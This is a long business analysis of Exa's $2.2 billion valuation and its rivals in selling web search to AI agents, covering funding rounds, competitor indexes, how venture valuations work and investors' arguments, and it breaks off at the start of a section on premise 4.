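# Exa's $2.2 billion valuation and the competition to sell web search to AI agents

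## What Exa sells and how it came to be valued at $2.2 billion

Exa is a San Francisco company that runs a web search engine for software instead of people. Its customers build AI products, above all AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. Exa sells these customers a web search API, a paid service that takes a query from a program and returns web results as data. On 20 May 2026, Exa announced that it had raised $250 million from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The deal valued the company at $2.2 billion, more than three times its value the previous autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen-Backed AI Search Startup Exa Valued at $2.2 Billion* (2026). Whether that valuation makes sense depends largely on whether search for agents becomes a big business of its own or a cheap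 component of something else.

### Why a language model needs search

A language model learns from text that stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so in May 2026 these models were about four, nine and ten months out of date. Later models have more recent cutoffs but still lag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

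Besides missing recent events, training teaches a model little about obscure facts and nothing about a company's private files. Developers connect the model to the company's own systems for private files and to a search service like Exa's for the public web. The model can then base its answer on the documents it retrieves instead of on its training alone, which engineers call grounding.

Users tend to forget the cutoff. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which people asked for code using the latest version of a library, as though the model were up to date. In three of them, the model mentioned its cutoff but still made suggestions. One user eventually realized the code assumed an outdated version and pasted in a link to the official documentation, which is roughly what a search tool does.

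Search usually improves answers, though not always. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models and had an automated judge rate the answers on a five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat chose to search on 140 prompts. Its factuality score on those prompts was 3.50 with search and 2.81 without, and models from xAI and DeepSeek gained by similar amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 prompts and scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). The revenue of a company that charges per request therefore depends on how often models search, as well as on what information they lack.

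### One request, step by step

Programming is a good example because libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programs rely on, change constantly. *exa-code* (Zeller, 2025), an Exa product announcement, describes a test with Prefect, a Python library for running data workflows. The task was to mark a function as the one that produces a certain report file. The correct code passes the file's address directly to a Prefect function called `materialize`. The test model instead passed the address through a parameter named `asset_uris`, which looks plausible but does not exist.

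With a search tool available, the same job goes like this:

1. **The model writes a query.** It does so in plain language. For documentation, Exa recommends naming the product, the exact operation and, where it matters, the version, so a good query might be "Prefect 3 documentation, mark a function as producing an asset". The model can also send along its objective, the larger task of which the search is one step. The objective tells the search engine which documents should rank first and which facts to pull out, Exa explains.
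2. **Exa ranks pages.** It compares the query with its index, the stored, searchable copy of the pages it can return. The program gets up to ten results by default and can ask for as many as 100, each with a title, an address and usually a publication date.
3. **Exa extracts passages.** Each result can carry "highlights", the excerpts that bear on the query. The coding product that Zeller describes goes further. It pulls code examples out of the pages, ranks the examples themselves and joins the best into one text of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which developers pay for models). If the examples don't answer the query, it sends whole documentation pages.
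4. **The model carries on.** The extracted text joins the material the model is working from, and the model writes the line with the correct call. If the passages don't settle the matter, it can fetch the full text of a promising page or change the query and search again.

Agents often search again. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.4 million searches that outside agents sent to an open research service in the second half of 2025. Sessions with more than one search averaged about four searches, typically 13 to 17 seconds apart. On average, 54% of the new words in later queries had already appeared in the text returned by earlier searches. In the Prefect case, an agent doing this would take the library's own term from the first result and then search for it.

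Cursor, an AI code editor, uses Exa to retrieve technical documentation, according to Lightspeed, a venture firm that has invested in Exa. But coding agents can also inspect a library's code on the local machine, without paying a search fee. *Update from Hell* (2026) followed ten combinations of agent and model through 203 library upgrades each. In all ten, agents inspected local code more often than they consulted documentation, release notes or similar evidence. Depending on the combination, they inspected local code in 77 to 180 of the upgrades and consulted documentation or similar evidence in 18 to 120.

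Exa's own staff tested search for coding agents under fairly narrow conditions. In *WebCode*, Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar (2026) started from library releases after 1 August 2025, dropped any change that a leading model already knew about, and rejected tasks that models could solve from the prompt alone. They published 33 tasks. Search is plainly worth paying for in such cases, where the fact is new or obscure and the model can't work it out.

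### How this differs from search for people

Will Bryk, Exa's co-founder and chief executive, argues in *Exa is Building the Search Engine for the AI Era* that ordinary search engines suit agents badly. He writes that they assume short keyword phrases and rank pages partly by what people click, and that website owners compete to game the ranking.

Agents do write longer queries than people do, though perhaps not as long as Exa's backers suggest. *Investing in Exa*, the lead investor's account of the deal (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes queries that can run to paragraphs, but these look like the exception. In the chatbot logs of Amani and colleagues, almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15 terms, compared with two to four for a typical human search. Ning and colleagues found averages of about 8 words in fact-seeking sessions and 13 in analytical ones. In *A Picture of Agentic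 Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran small open models on questions that people had typed into Bing, and the models' queries were about as long as the originals, at six or seven words. None of these logs comes from Exa, whose customers may well send harder questions.

In Cerebral Valley's interview *Exa (prev. Metaphor) aims to reshape web search* (2024), conducted on the day the company took its present name, Bryk said some customers wanted ten results per query, others a thousand, and some wanted millions to build datasets. But the chatbots that Amani and colleagues observed received on average only 5 to 14 results per query, fewer than Google typically returns. They ran 1.8 to 4.6 queries per prompt, which brought the total to between 14 and 43 results per prompt.

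People and programs differ more clearly in the form of result they need. A person wants a list of links and opens one or two, while a program needs the text, and preferably little of it, since every extra token costs money and can distract the model. When Ahn and colleagues compared what different providers extracted from the same page, the lengths ranged from about the right amount to 13 times as much, and the excess was all menus, sidebars and similar page elements. Speed matters too, because an agent may call several tools before it answers. Exa advertised a latency (the time from request to result) of under 450 milliseconds in September 2025 and under 200 by May 2026. It also sells searches that run for minutes, for customers who prefer a complete list of companies or people to a quick one.

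Exa carries no advertising, and it says this frees it from bad incentives, because it has no reason to rank results by anything but quality. Its favourite example is the query "companies in SF building futuristic hardware", for which, Exa (2024) claimed, Google returned articles written to attract clicks and Exa returned the companies. The argument is reasonable, but a search engine without human readers has no attention to sell, so all its income has to come from fees. And as Ning and colleagues point out, agents don't click on results, so the engine lacks the data that search companies have long used to learn which results people found useful.

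### From Metaphor to Exa

Bryk and his co-founder, Jeff Wang, were roommates at Harvard, where they built a search engine based on links that users contributed. They started the company as Metaphor in 2021 and went through the start-up programme Y Combinator that summer. The idea came from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Bryk reasoned that if software could handle text that well, a search engine should be able to answer a complicated request by its meaning instead of its keywords.

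Exa, then called Metaphor, launched its search engine in November 2022 and intended it for people. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, and developers building the first products on language models began asking for access to the search through an API, which the company started selling in early 2023. Bryk later told Cerebral Valley that Google works fine for many of the things people search for, and that the customers for a redesigned search had turned out to be companies putting AI into their products. Metaphor renamed itself Exa on 1 February 2024, when it had seven staff. More than 4,000 developers had signed up in the preceding months.

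Three announcements of new money followed.

| Date | Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Seed and Series A together | $22 million | about $70 million (implied) | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 | Series B | $85 million | $700 million | Benchmark |
| 20 May 2026 | Series C | $250 million | $2.2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |

The first row combines two rounds; Exa's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2024), put the Series A alone at $17 million. Exa gave no valuation at the time, so the one in the table is derived from Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark Bets Big on Exa* (2025), which described the $700 million valuation as ten times that of the 2024 round. For the last row, Bryk gave two sums on the same day, $225 million in his essay for Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter and $250 million in the company's announcement. Neither text explains the difference. Bloomberg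 Law and Latham & Watkins (2026) also give $250 million. The valuation in that row may already be out of date. In November 2026 the newsletter Newcomer reported talks on a round at about $7 billion, according to Faisal's *Exa in Talks to Raise Series D* (2026), but Exa has not confirmed them.

### What Exa reported at the raise

Bryk (2026) wrote in *Exa raises $250M Series C to build the search engine for AIs* that more than 5,000 companies and 400,000 developers used Exa. He named five of the companies: Cursor; Cognition, which makes a coding agent; HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software; OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one service; and Monday.com, which makes software for managing work. He also wrote that nearly every coding agent now used Exa, and that Exa's code search had been worse than Google's only six months earlier.

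If the developer counts of 2024 and 2026 measure the same thing, the number of developers grew about a hundredfold in a little over two years. That growth is weak evidence of income, because the announcement doesn't separate paying customers from free users and gives no revenue. A "company using Exa" could be a large software firm that sends millions of queries a month or a start-up that tried the service once.

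Bryk said the money would pay for a new generation of search models and for enough machines to handle hundreds of thousands of searches per second. Even a steady 100,000 per second comes to 8.6 billion searches a day, so Exa is building mostly for demand that it expects but has not reported. Exa is also spending part of the money on sales. It was hiring sales and marketing staff worldwide, and Marcus Holm, the president of the software company LaunchDarkly, was to join as chief revenue officer.

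### What a venture valuation is

Exa's $2.2 billion valuation is the price per share that investors negotiated in its venture round, multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody offered to buy the whole company for that sum. Exa raised $250 million by selling newly created shares. Those shares amount to about 11% of the company if the valuation includes the new money, as is usual, or about 10% if it doesn't.

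The multiplication values all shares equally, though they are seldom worth the same. New investors normally get preferred shares, which have protections that the common shares of founders and employees lack. Exa has not published its terms, but suppose its latest investors have the right to get their money back before anyone else, and someone buys the company for $500 million. They would get $250 million, whereas an 11% stake without that right would bring them about $57 million. Investors with such protection can accept a high price per share.

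Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) tried to measure the effect in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*. They used the terms in legal filings to estimate the value of each class of share at 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double. If Exa's $2.2 billion valuation were overstated by 48%, its fair value would be about $1.5 billion. The overstatement may be smaller in 2026, because Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that deal terms favoured founders, which presumably means fewer protections for investors.

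The same conditions pushed prices up, though. AI companies raised more than 60% of the venture money that went to companies on Carta, a platform for managing share ownership, in the first quarter of 2026. Some AI start-ups were also selling shares at two prices within weeks of each other, a practice that Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step* compares to selling one house twice in an afternoon. There is no sign that Exa did this. Its $2.2 billion valuation is based on the price that one group of well-informed investors agreed to pay for about a tenth of the company, at a time when investors had a great deal of money to put into AI companies.

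## The companies that sell web search to AI agents

In November 2025, six months before Andreessen Horowitz led Exa's round, four of the firm's staff surveyed the companies selling search to AI products. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Search Wars* that dozens of start-ups were competing and that most offered similar services, from ranked results to longer research jobs. The start-ups differed more in where their results came from.

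A company that wants its own search results has to run crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their content. It stores the copies in an index, revisits pages that change, and ranks the stored pages for each query. It can instead pass each query to another company's search engine and return the results. This kind of service, called a wrapper, costs little to start, but its supplier can raise the price or cut it off.

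Bryk said that most of Exa's rivals are wrappers around other search engines, and that the world has more space programmes than independent search engines. It is hard to establish how many of the rivals are wrappers. Cui and colleagues also wrote that some providers relied on outside indexes, but did not name those providers.

### Parallel Web Systems

Exa's closest rival is Parallel Web Systems, of Palo Alto. Its founder, Parag Agrawal, was chief executive of Twitter until Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and forced him out. Parallel raised $30 million in January 2024. In November 2025 it raised another $100 million at a valuation of $740 million, in a round led jointly by the venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Index Ventures. On 29 April 2026, Parallel (2026) announced a further $100 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by Sequoia Capital. That brought its total funding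 to $230 million.

Parallel sells a search API, much like Exa's, that returns up to ten results with short excerpts. It also sells a slower Task API for filling in tables and reports. The customer specifies the fields, and Parallel searches the web, reads what it finds and completes them over 10 to 15 minutes, with a citation and a confidence score for its findings, according to *Parallel*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Parallel's other products monitor pages for changes or compile lists of companies that fit a description.

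The customers that Parallel names do a lot of research. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, uses Parallel to find public legal documents in more than 60 jurisdictions. Opendoor, which buys and sells homes, uses it to research each property's homeowners' association, and two large American insurers use it in processing claims. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, is also a customer, and Index Ventures lists Clay and Sourcegraph as well. According to SiliconANGLE's *Parag Agrawal’s startup raises $100M to build a parallel web* (2026), Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, said that giving agents Google Search isn't enough because they need finer control over which websites they use.

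Parallel says it has its own web index. Cui and colleagues wrote that the company was adding millions of pages a day, but the April announcement doesn't include the total number of pages.

On 19 May 2026, the day before Exa announced its funding round, Parallel launched Index, a scheme to pay publishers when agents use their work. The first partners included The Atlantic, the data companies PitchBook and ZoomInfo, and Fortune, which also published the main account of how the scheme works, Fortune (2026). Payments follow the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each participant the average amount it adds to a joint gain, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. Suppose two articles contain the same fact, and the fact is worth six cents to an agent's task. Whichever article comes first adds six cents and the other adds nothing, so each publisher gets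 three cents. If only one article contained the fact, its publisher would get all six.

Real contributions are much harder to measure, and at launch the scheme covered only agents that use Parallel's own tools. If many publishers join, Parallel could offer material that ordinary crawlers can't reach. But its costs would then rise with every task, as Sacra points out, and publishers could withdraw or ask for more.

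### How Exa and Parallel compare

Parallel's $2 billion valuation and Exa's $2.2 billion valuation became public three weeks apart. Exa raised more money and sold about 11% of the company, while Parallel sold about 5%. By then Exa had raised at least $357 million in total, by Sacra's count, and Parallel had raised $230 million. The difference matters because both companies have to pay for crawling and machines before customers run searches.

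Exa's valuation rose 3.1-fold in eight months, and Parallel's rose 2.7-fold in five. Part of each increase is the new cash. If all four valuations include the money raised in their own rounds, then without the new cash, investors valued Exa at about 2.8 times its previous valuation and Parallel at about 2.6 times.

Parallel reached a valuation of about $2 billion with a much shorter record than Exa, which had been selling search to developers since early 2023. Index Ventures' *Building for the Web's Second User* says Parallel launched its search API in August 2025 and calls it the first one built for AI agents. Bryk makes nearly the same claim for Exa's 2023 API. Exa reported 400,000 developers and Parallel 100,000, so investors valued Exa at about $5,500 per developer and Parallel at $20,000. The more likely explanation for the gap is that neither group of investors gave much weight to developer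 counts, though Parallel's developers may spend far more. Neither company disclosed its revenue when it announced its round.

Exa's and Parallel's products overlap, though their named customers suggest that Exa is strong in coding agents and Parallel in professional research. Exa sells searches that run for minutes, and Parallel has moved towards quicker ones, adding a "Turbo" search mode in July 2026 and a "Fast" one in August. In October Parallel (2026) introduced a service that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from the web in under a second. The following month OpenRouter, one of the five Exa customers Bryk had named in May, began offering that service to its own users.

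The founders also tell investors nearly the same story. In *Parallel Web Systems*, Chowdhry quotes Agrawal as saying that agents will use the web a thousand times more than people ever have. Bryk expects language models to run a thousand times more searches than Google handles today. The two similar valuations do little to confirm each other, even though different firms led the rounds. Anyone still negotiating Exa's price in May could see what Sequoia had just paid for Parallel, and both prices depend on the same forecast, so both are probably too high if it is wrong.

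### New companies with an index

Two more start-ups that claim to have their own indexes appeared within about three months of Exa's raise. One of them, Seltz, announced $12.5 million of seed funding in June 2026. Its founder, Antonio Mallia, has a doctorate in information retrieval from New York University and worked at Amazon. Kahn (2026) reports in *Seltz, a startup rebuilding web search for AI agents, raises $12.5 million* that the company has 15 people, only about six of them full-time, but that its system crawls hundreds of millions of pages a day.

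Keenable raised $26 million in August in a round led by the venture firm Accel. Andrey Styskin, one of its two founders, previously ran search, AI and cloud at Yandex, the Russian search company. Exa has also recruited from Yandex, including the head of its search backend, according to Bryk's announcement. Keenable says its index holds more than 100 billion documents and that several AI labs use it in production. But according to Quasa's *Keenable Raises $26M for a 100-Billion-Document Index* (2026), it doesn't name the labs or publish its revenue or query volume.

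Index size is a poor guide to quality. Bryk says that Exa's crawlers track over 500 billion web addresses, but a crawler can know of an address without having copied the page, and a count of documents may include duplicates and dead pages. Still, if 15 people can put an independent index on sale, such indexes are easier to start than the comparison with space programmes implies. Neither Seltz nor Keenable has been selling for long enough to show whether a small company can keep an index fresh and complete.

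### Search engines for people that also sell to software

Brave, best known for its privacy-focused web browser, already had a search engine for people and sells access to the same index through an API. In February 2026, Brave said that western companies ran just three independent search indexes of global scale, and that its own was the only one that didn't belong to a technology giant. The other two are presumably Google's and Microsoft's. Brave's count excludes Exa and Parallel, evidently because it doesn't consider their indexes large enough or independent enough.

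Brave may well be the largest independent supplier in this market. JP Schmetz, who runs advertising for Brave Search, told MediaPost that the API receives several billion queries a month, compared with a little over 2 billion on the search engine. By those figures, Brave already serves more searches to software than to people. *Brave Search queries gain 56% in a year to 2.7bn a month* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search engine had grown to 2.7 billion queries a month by November 2026. Schmetz put the index at more than 40 billion pages and named three major customers: Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, and the model developers Cohere and Mistral. Sacra reports that Brave supplies most of the top ten language models but doesn't list them.

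The same profile attributes more than 200,000 of the developer sign-ups for Brave's API to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Such developers can switch search providers quickly. In June 2026, Parallel announced that OpenClaw now came with free web search from Parallel by default. A large index also increases legal risk. Montti (2026), in *NY Times Accuses Brave Of Scraping And Exploiting Content*, reports that the New York Times has sued Brave over the sale of the newspaper's journalism to AI companies.

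Perplexity is a much bigger business, but selling search for other companies' software is a sideline. It runs a website that answers questions with citations and sells the same ability to developers in two forms. Its Sonar models return a finished answer, and a separate search API returns ranked results for the customer's own model to read. Asplund, writing for Sacra in *Exa at $10M growing 11x YoY*, gives a valuation of $20 billion and describes Perplexity as an answer engine with an API bolted on. That valuation covers the whole company, so it is hard to infer from it what the API is worth. Kahn writes that Perplexity has reportedly been working on its own index and crawlers, but does not make clear how far its results depend on them.

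You.com also started as a search engine for the public and became a supplier of APIs during 2025 and 2026. *Web Search APIs for AI Agents* (2026), a buyer's guide to nine products, describes You.com's customers as mostly large companies that want security certification and a promise that You.com will not keep their data. One of You.com's products is built for financial research. The guide doesn't say whose index You.com searches.

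A search engine with its own users and brand can still be a wrapper. Kagi, which charges people for search without advertising and has more than 75,000 members, also sells an API. Kagi says it combines the results of leading search engines, re-ranks them and filters out spam.

### Tavily, Firecrawl and Jina AI

Tavily grew out of GPT Researcher, an open-source program from 2023 that let a language model search the web, judge the sources and write up what it found. Its search API is the default in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, so it is the first one many developers use.

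Sources disagree about where Tavily gets its results. Cui and colleagues wrote that it crawls the web periodically and uses a trained model to decide when to revisit each page, so a shop's prices may be checked hourly and an old blog post much less often. Sacra's profile of Parallel lists Tavily among services that are typically built on top of existing search engines. Both could be true if Tavily finds pages through someone else's engine and then fetches them itself. Its chief executive, Rotem Weiss, offers some support for that reading in Calcalist's *Nebius to acquire one-year-old Israeli AI startup Tavily*, where he contrasts Tavily's "dynamic information extraction" with the approach of traditional search companies.

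On 10 February 2026, Nebius announced that it was buying Tavily. Nebius rents out computing power for AI, and was once part of Yandex but gave up the search engine when the group broke up. Neither side published a price, but Calcalist reported $275 million in cash, rising to as much as $400 million if Tavily meets targets. Tavily had about 30 employees and had raised $25 million. Its users included IBM, Amazon Web Services, Cohere and the database company MongoDB, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure giant Nebius buys agentic search startup Tavily* (2026). Globes' *Nebius buys Israeli agentic search co Tavily* (2026) reports that the team kept its brand and existing customers. Nebius wanted the search service as part of a platform on which companies build and run agents.

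Nebius's purchase of Tavily is a useful check on Exa's valuation because Nebius bought the whole company, while Exa's investors bought about a tenth of Exa. Tavily was well known and claimed 700,000 users, but it sold three months before Exa's round for an eighth of Exa's $2.2 billion valuation, or less than a fifth if it meets every target. Exa's investors would argue that Tavily was worth less because it lacked a full index of its own, and they may be right that this explains much of the gap. The way venture rounds are priced probably explains some of it too.

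A few months earlier, Elastic had bought Jina AI, in a deal Asplund dates to October 2025. Elastic makes software that companies use to search their own data. Asplund groups Jina AI with Exa, Parallel and Tavily as search APIs built for AI. Within five months, two of those four businesses had agreed to be bought by companies that sell broader products.

Firecrawl, which remains a separate product, began as a tool for reading web pages rather than searching for them. A customer can give it an address and get clean text, have it copy an entire site, or have it operate pages that show their content only after clicks. Its search function returns the full text of the pages it finds. The software is open source, so a customer with enough engineers can run it without paying Firecrawl. The buyer's guide praises it for jobs that need whole pages but doesn't specify which index its search uses.

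### Google, Microsoft and the services that copy Google's results

SerpApi and Serper sell Google's search results as data. Their software submits a query to Google, reads the page of results and returns the titles, addresses and short descriptions. SerpApi does the same with more than 15 search engines. These services were first meant for marketing specialists who want to know where a website ranks, and they still suit that work best. They don't return the text of the pages they list, so an agent's developer has to add a separate step that fetches and cleans each page.

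Google's index is still a strong attraction. Kahn writes that it is generally considered the best, because billions of daily users let Google see more of the web than any rival can. A start-up that buys from SerpApi can use Google's results without an agreement with Google. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, alleging that it had got around protections against automated access, so every product built on such a service carries legal risk.

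Google offers developers search mostly as part of its model services. In July 2026 Google Cloud and Parallel also announced a partnership to provide web search on Google's platform for building agents. So Google, which owns the strongest index, is willing to distribute a start-up's search if that makes the platform more attractive.

Microsoft used to sell Bing results to anyone through an API, and many smaller search products relied on it. In 2025 it closed that API and directed developers to a paid service that supplies Bing results only inside Microsoft's own tools for building agents. Cui and colleagues saw this as an attempt to control the whole product. Former customers who wanted raw results had to find them elsewhere, which created an opening for independent providers.

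Microsoft became a competitor to Exa in June 2026, within weeks of Exa's raise, when it launched Web IQ, which it described as a search engine for AI systems. Web IQ uses the Bing index with a new retrieval system on top, and it returns passages instead of whole documents. Jordi Ribas, who heads search at Microsoft, told Search Engine Land that ranking matters less to agents than to people, and that agents need the right information extracted from the documents and delivered fast. Exa makes a very similar pitch, but Microsoft has been crawling the web for decades.

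For now, Microsoft limits access to Web IQ to selected large customers that build agents at scale. The only customer quoted on its product page is Nasdaq, which uses Web IQ in its software for company boards. Smaller developers, who make up most of the 400,000 that Exa counts, still have to use the older Bing service or an independent provider. If Microsoft opens Web IQ to everyone, Exa will face a competitor that is also independent of Google and has far more money.

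### The developers of the models

OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers compete with Exa by building web search tools into their own model services. They are also potential customers, because those tools need a source of search results.

The AI labs' search suppliers are known mostly from press reports. Kahn writes that OpenAI was reportedly a customer of SerpApi while also working on its own index, and that Anthropic and Mistral reportedly relied on Brave. Brave's Schmetz has named Mistral as a customer, but the suppliers have not confirmed the other two arrangements. Mallia argues from these arrangements that even the largest labs have not built independent search, which leaves a market for companies like his. He has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI's reported work on an index suggests that this market could shrink.

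Whether smaller developers build or buy search depends on their scale. Cui and colleagues describe one model team that bought search from outside because it decided its engineers' time was better spent on the product. Independent search companies now openly seek such teams as customers. Parallel introduced an offer for model labs on 1 December 2026, and Keenable addresses its home page to AI labs as well as agents.

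### The providers side by side

The customer lists in the table overlap. Monday.com is listed as a customer of both Exa and Tavily, and Cohere as a customer of both Brave and Tavily. According to Cui and colleagues, some customers use several providers at once, for instance one for speed and another for complicated queries. A provider that lists a famous customer may therefore handle only some of that customer's searches. Valuations are the latest available as of May 2026, except for those of start-ups that appeared later.

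| Provider | Source of results | Owner or last valuation | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | Own index | $2.2 billion (May 2026) | Cursor, Cognition, HubSpot, OpenRouter, Monday.com |
| Parallel | Own index | $2 billion (April 2026) | Harvey, Notion, Opendoor, Clay |
| Seltz (announced June 2026) | Own index | Raised $12.5 million | None named |
| Keenable (launched August 2026) | Own index | Raised $26 million | Unnamed AI labs |
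| Brave | Own index | Brave, the browser company | Snowflake, Cohere, Mistral; reportedly Anthropic |
| Perplexity | Reportedly building its own index | $20 billion (2025) | Developers who want finished answers or ranked results |
| You.com | Unclear | Valuation not established | Large companies |
| Kagi | Other search engines, re-ranked | Valuation not established | Mainly individual subscribers |
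| Tavily | Disputed: selective crawling or other engines | Nebius, for a reported $275–400 million | IBM, Amazon Web Services, Cohere, MongoDB, Monday.com |
| Firecrawl | Fetches pages itself; search index unclear | Valuation not established | Developers who need whole pages |
| Jina AI | Unclear | Elastic | Developers of AI products |
| SerpApi, Serper | Google's result pages; SerpApi also copies other engines | Valuation not established | Marketing specialists; reportedly OpenAI (SerpApi) |
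| Google | Own index | Alphabet | Developers using its models and cloud |
| Microsoft | Bing index and licensed sources | Microsoft | Selected large companies, including Nasdaq |

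## The investors' case for search as a separate business

Google, Microsoft and the model developers can all supply search to agents themselves, so investors who value an independent supplier at $2 billion need a reason to think there is room for it. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed published their reasons on the day of Exa's raise. Sequoia gave its reasons for backing Parallel when it led that company's round in April, and in a podcast with Agrawal in July. Put together, their arguments come to five premises and a conclusion:

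1. Nearly every useful agent needs fresh information from outside the model.
2. Agents will search far more than people do.
3. Agents' queries are long, concern rare facts, and vary in how fast and how complete the results must be, so search engines built for people serve them badly.
4. Few companies can build a whole search system, so those that have one are hard to copy.
5. Most companies will buy search instead of building it.

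Conclusion: a large independent supplier of search to agents can exist.

The investors offer some evidence for premises 1, 3 and 5, mostly what customers and founders told them. Premise 2 is a forecast. Premise 4 combines the fact that few companies have built a search engine with a forecast that this will stay true. All these firms own shares in the companies they praise. Lightspeed's *Next Big Shift in Search* (2025) acknowledges this with the words "I'm biased".

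### Premise 1: agents need fresh information

Wang and colleagues, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, say that every meaningful use of AI, from coding agents to office assistants, increasingly depends on outside information, and that everything downstream breaks if that information is stale or wrong. Lightspeed's *Tripling Down on Exa to build the Search Engine for AI* (2026) contains nearly the same sentence. The two announcements also share the phrases "frozen in time" and "no ordinary team", so they probably draw on common material and shouldn't count as independent judgements.

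Index Ventures recalls that Agrawal bet a few years ago that models would still need to search the web, when most people expected training on the whole internet to make that unnecessary. He also thinks better models will increase the need for search. In Sequoia Capital's July podcast, *Parallel's Parag Agrawal*, he says that whenever someone releases a better model, rival model developers find it harder to compete, while Parallel gains new tasks in which its search is useful.

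Sequoia backed Parallel mainly because it believes that using the web is a core function of all long-running agents, which keep working in the background for long periods. Andrew Reed, the Sequoia partner who joined Parallel's board, made this argument to the Wall Street Journal, according to SiliconANGLE. An investor who believes this doesn't have to guess whether legal, insurance or sales agents will do best, because Parallel can sell to all of them.

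Not every use of an AI agent requires web search. Coding agents can often find what they need in local code, and search doesn't improve every model's answers. Agrawal himself estimates that customers will want web access in nine out of ten uses. But the investors' argument can still hold if many valuable tasks need the web at some point, which is well supported.

### Premise 2: agents will search far more than people

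Wang and colleagues expect agents to search thousands of times more than people, but they don't show how they got the number. Agrawal gives Sequoia Capital the fullest account of where such a multiple could come from:

- **One prompt, several searches.** A typical search agent runs 5 to 20 searches to answer one request, even when it replies within seconds. Agrawal thinks that this alone gives perhaps ten times as many searches as before.
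- **One program, many cases.** A lender has 10,000 small businesses on its books, and its staff check each of them every month for signs of trouble. A developer hands the job to agents and runs it every week. Agrawal puts the result at hundreds of thousands of searches, or even a million, from one person's decision.
- **Agents that start work themselves.** Agrawal once wrote a prompt for an agent that prepares him for meetings. It now runs tens or hundreds of searches before each one. In a couple of years, he expects, many customers will leave standing instructions, so that a change on the web sets an agent to work.

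Reed raised the last of these himself. He said Parallel's customers often describe agents that watch the web and act when something happens, and he asked whether people or agents would start most searches.

Reed guessed that he used to do 20 or 30 Google searches a day before ChatGPT. A thousand times that is 20,000 to 30,000 searches, or 2,000 to 3,000 requests a day at ten searches per request. Nobody types that many requests, so the forecast depends on either much deeper research for each one or a great deal of work that no person starts. Agrawal believes his agents already do 100 to 1,000 times as many searches as he once did, but he calls people like himself outliers and says he is probably spending more on background agents than he should. He expects their use to grow only as far as the results are worth the cost.

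Lightspeed and the heads of the two companies disagree about whether agents already search more than people do. In May 2026, Lightspeed wrote that agents "already search orders of magnitude more than humans do". On the same day, Bryk wrote that agents would overtake people during the year. Two months later, Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked Agrawal whether agents now made more queries than people, and he replied, "I don't think yet." Lightspeed gives no figures, and it is hard to see how its claim could be right if Bryk and Agrawal are even roughly correct.

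Wang and colleagues quote one unnamed AI company as saying that "if we could search 100% of the time, we probably would". The company said that it was limited by computing power, latency and cost. This is evidence that demand for search will grow as search gets cheaper and faster. But a provider that cuts its price to win those extra searches earns more only if the volume grows faster than the price falls.

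### Premise 3: the trade-off between cost, latency and completeness

The claim about long queries is weaker than the claim about what different agents need back, since most of the agent queries that researchers have logged are fairly short. Wang and colleagues concede that simple keyword search is a commodity, cheap and easy to supply. They place the value in rare and changing information, and in the trade-off between cost, latency and completeness. They call this trade-off a Pareto frontier, the set of best available combinations, where improving one measure means worsening another.

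Their two examples are voice assistants and the identity checks known as "know your customer".

Suppose someone phones a clinic and asks a voice assistant whether the pharmacy next door is open on a public holiday. The assistant has to understand the speech, search, compose a reply and speak it, and the caller will notice a pause of even a second or two. The search only has to find one reliable page, but it has to do so in a fraction of a second. It also has to be cheap, because the assistant may take thousands of such calls.

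A bank opening an account for a company, by contrast, needs to know who owns the company and whether any of the owners has a record of fraud or is under sanctions. An agent might search company registers, court records and news reports in several languages, trying different spellings of each name. The search can take ten minutes because nobody is waiting on the phone. But if the agent misses the one page that reports a conviction, the bank may accept a customer it should have refused. Wang and colleagues say such a check can involve scanning millions of pages.

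As Agrawal describes it, Parallel's engine can serve both customers, but it has to trade thoroughness for speed. The engine first cuts tens or hundreds of billions of documents down to thousands. A series of increasingly large ranking models then narrows these to the best passages, about a thousand tokens in total. A fast search uses less computing at each stage than a thorough one. Parallel allowed about three seconds per search until July 2026, when it released a version that takes 200 milliseconds. In a slower search, a research agent can even fetch new pages after the request arrives, which is impossible during a phone call.

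Search engines for people settled on one point in this trade-off because people want a few results immediately. Agrawal gives the example of a public company's latest revenue. The authoritative source is a filing with the regulator, where the number might be on page 73 of a PDF. Most people would rather click on a page that loads quickly and has the number at the top, so such pages rank well. An agent doesn't need this compromise because the search engine can give it the right passage of the filing. Agrawal, who has a commercial interest in Parallel, claims that agents using it mostly need fewer than half the tokens they would need with Google, and that their answers are more accurate.

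These points are convincing about the search products of 2025, but less so about what Google or Microsoft could offer. Either company could sell agents a different search product from the one it gives people, as Microsoft's Web IQ shows.

### Premise 4: few companies can build a whole search system

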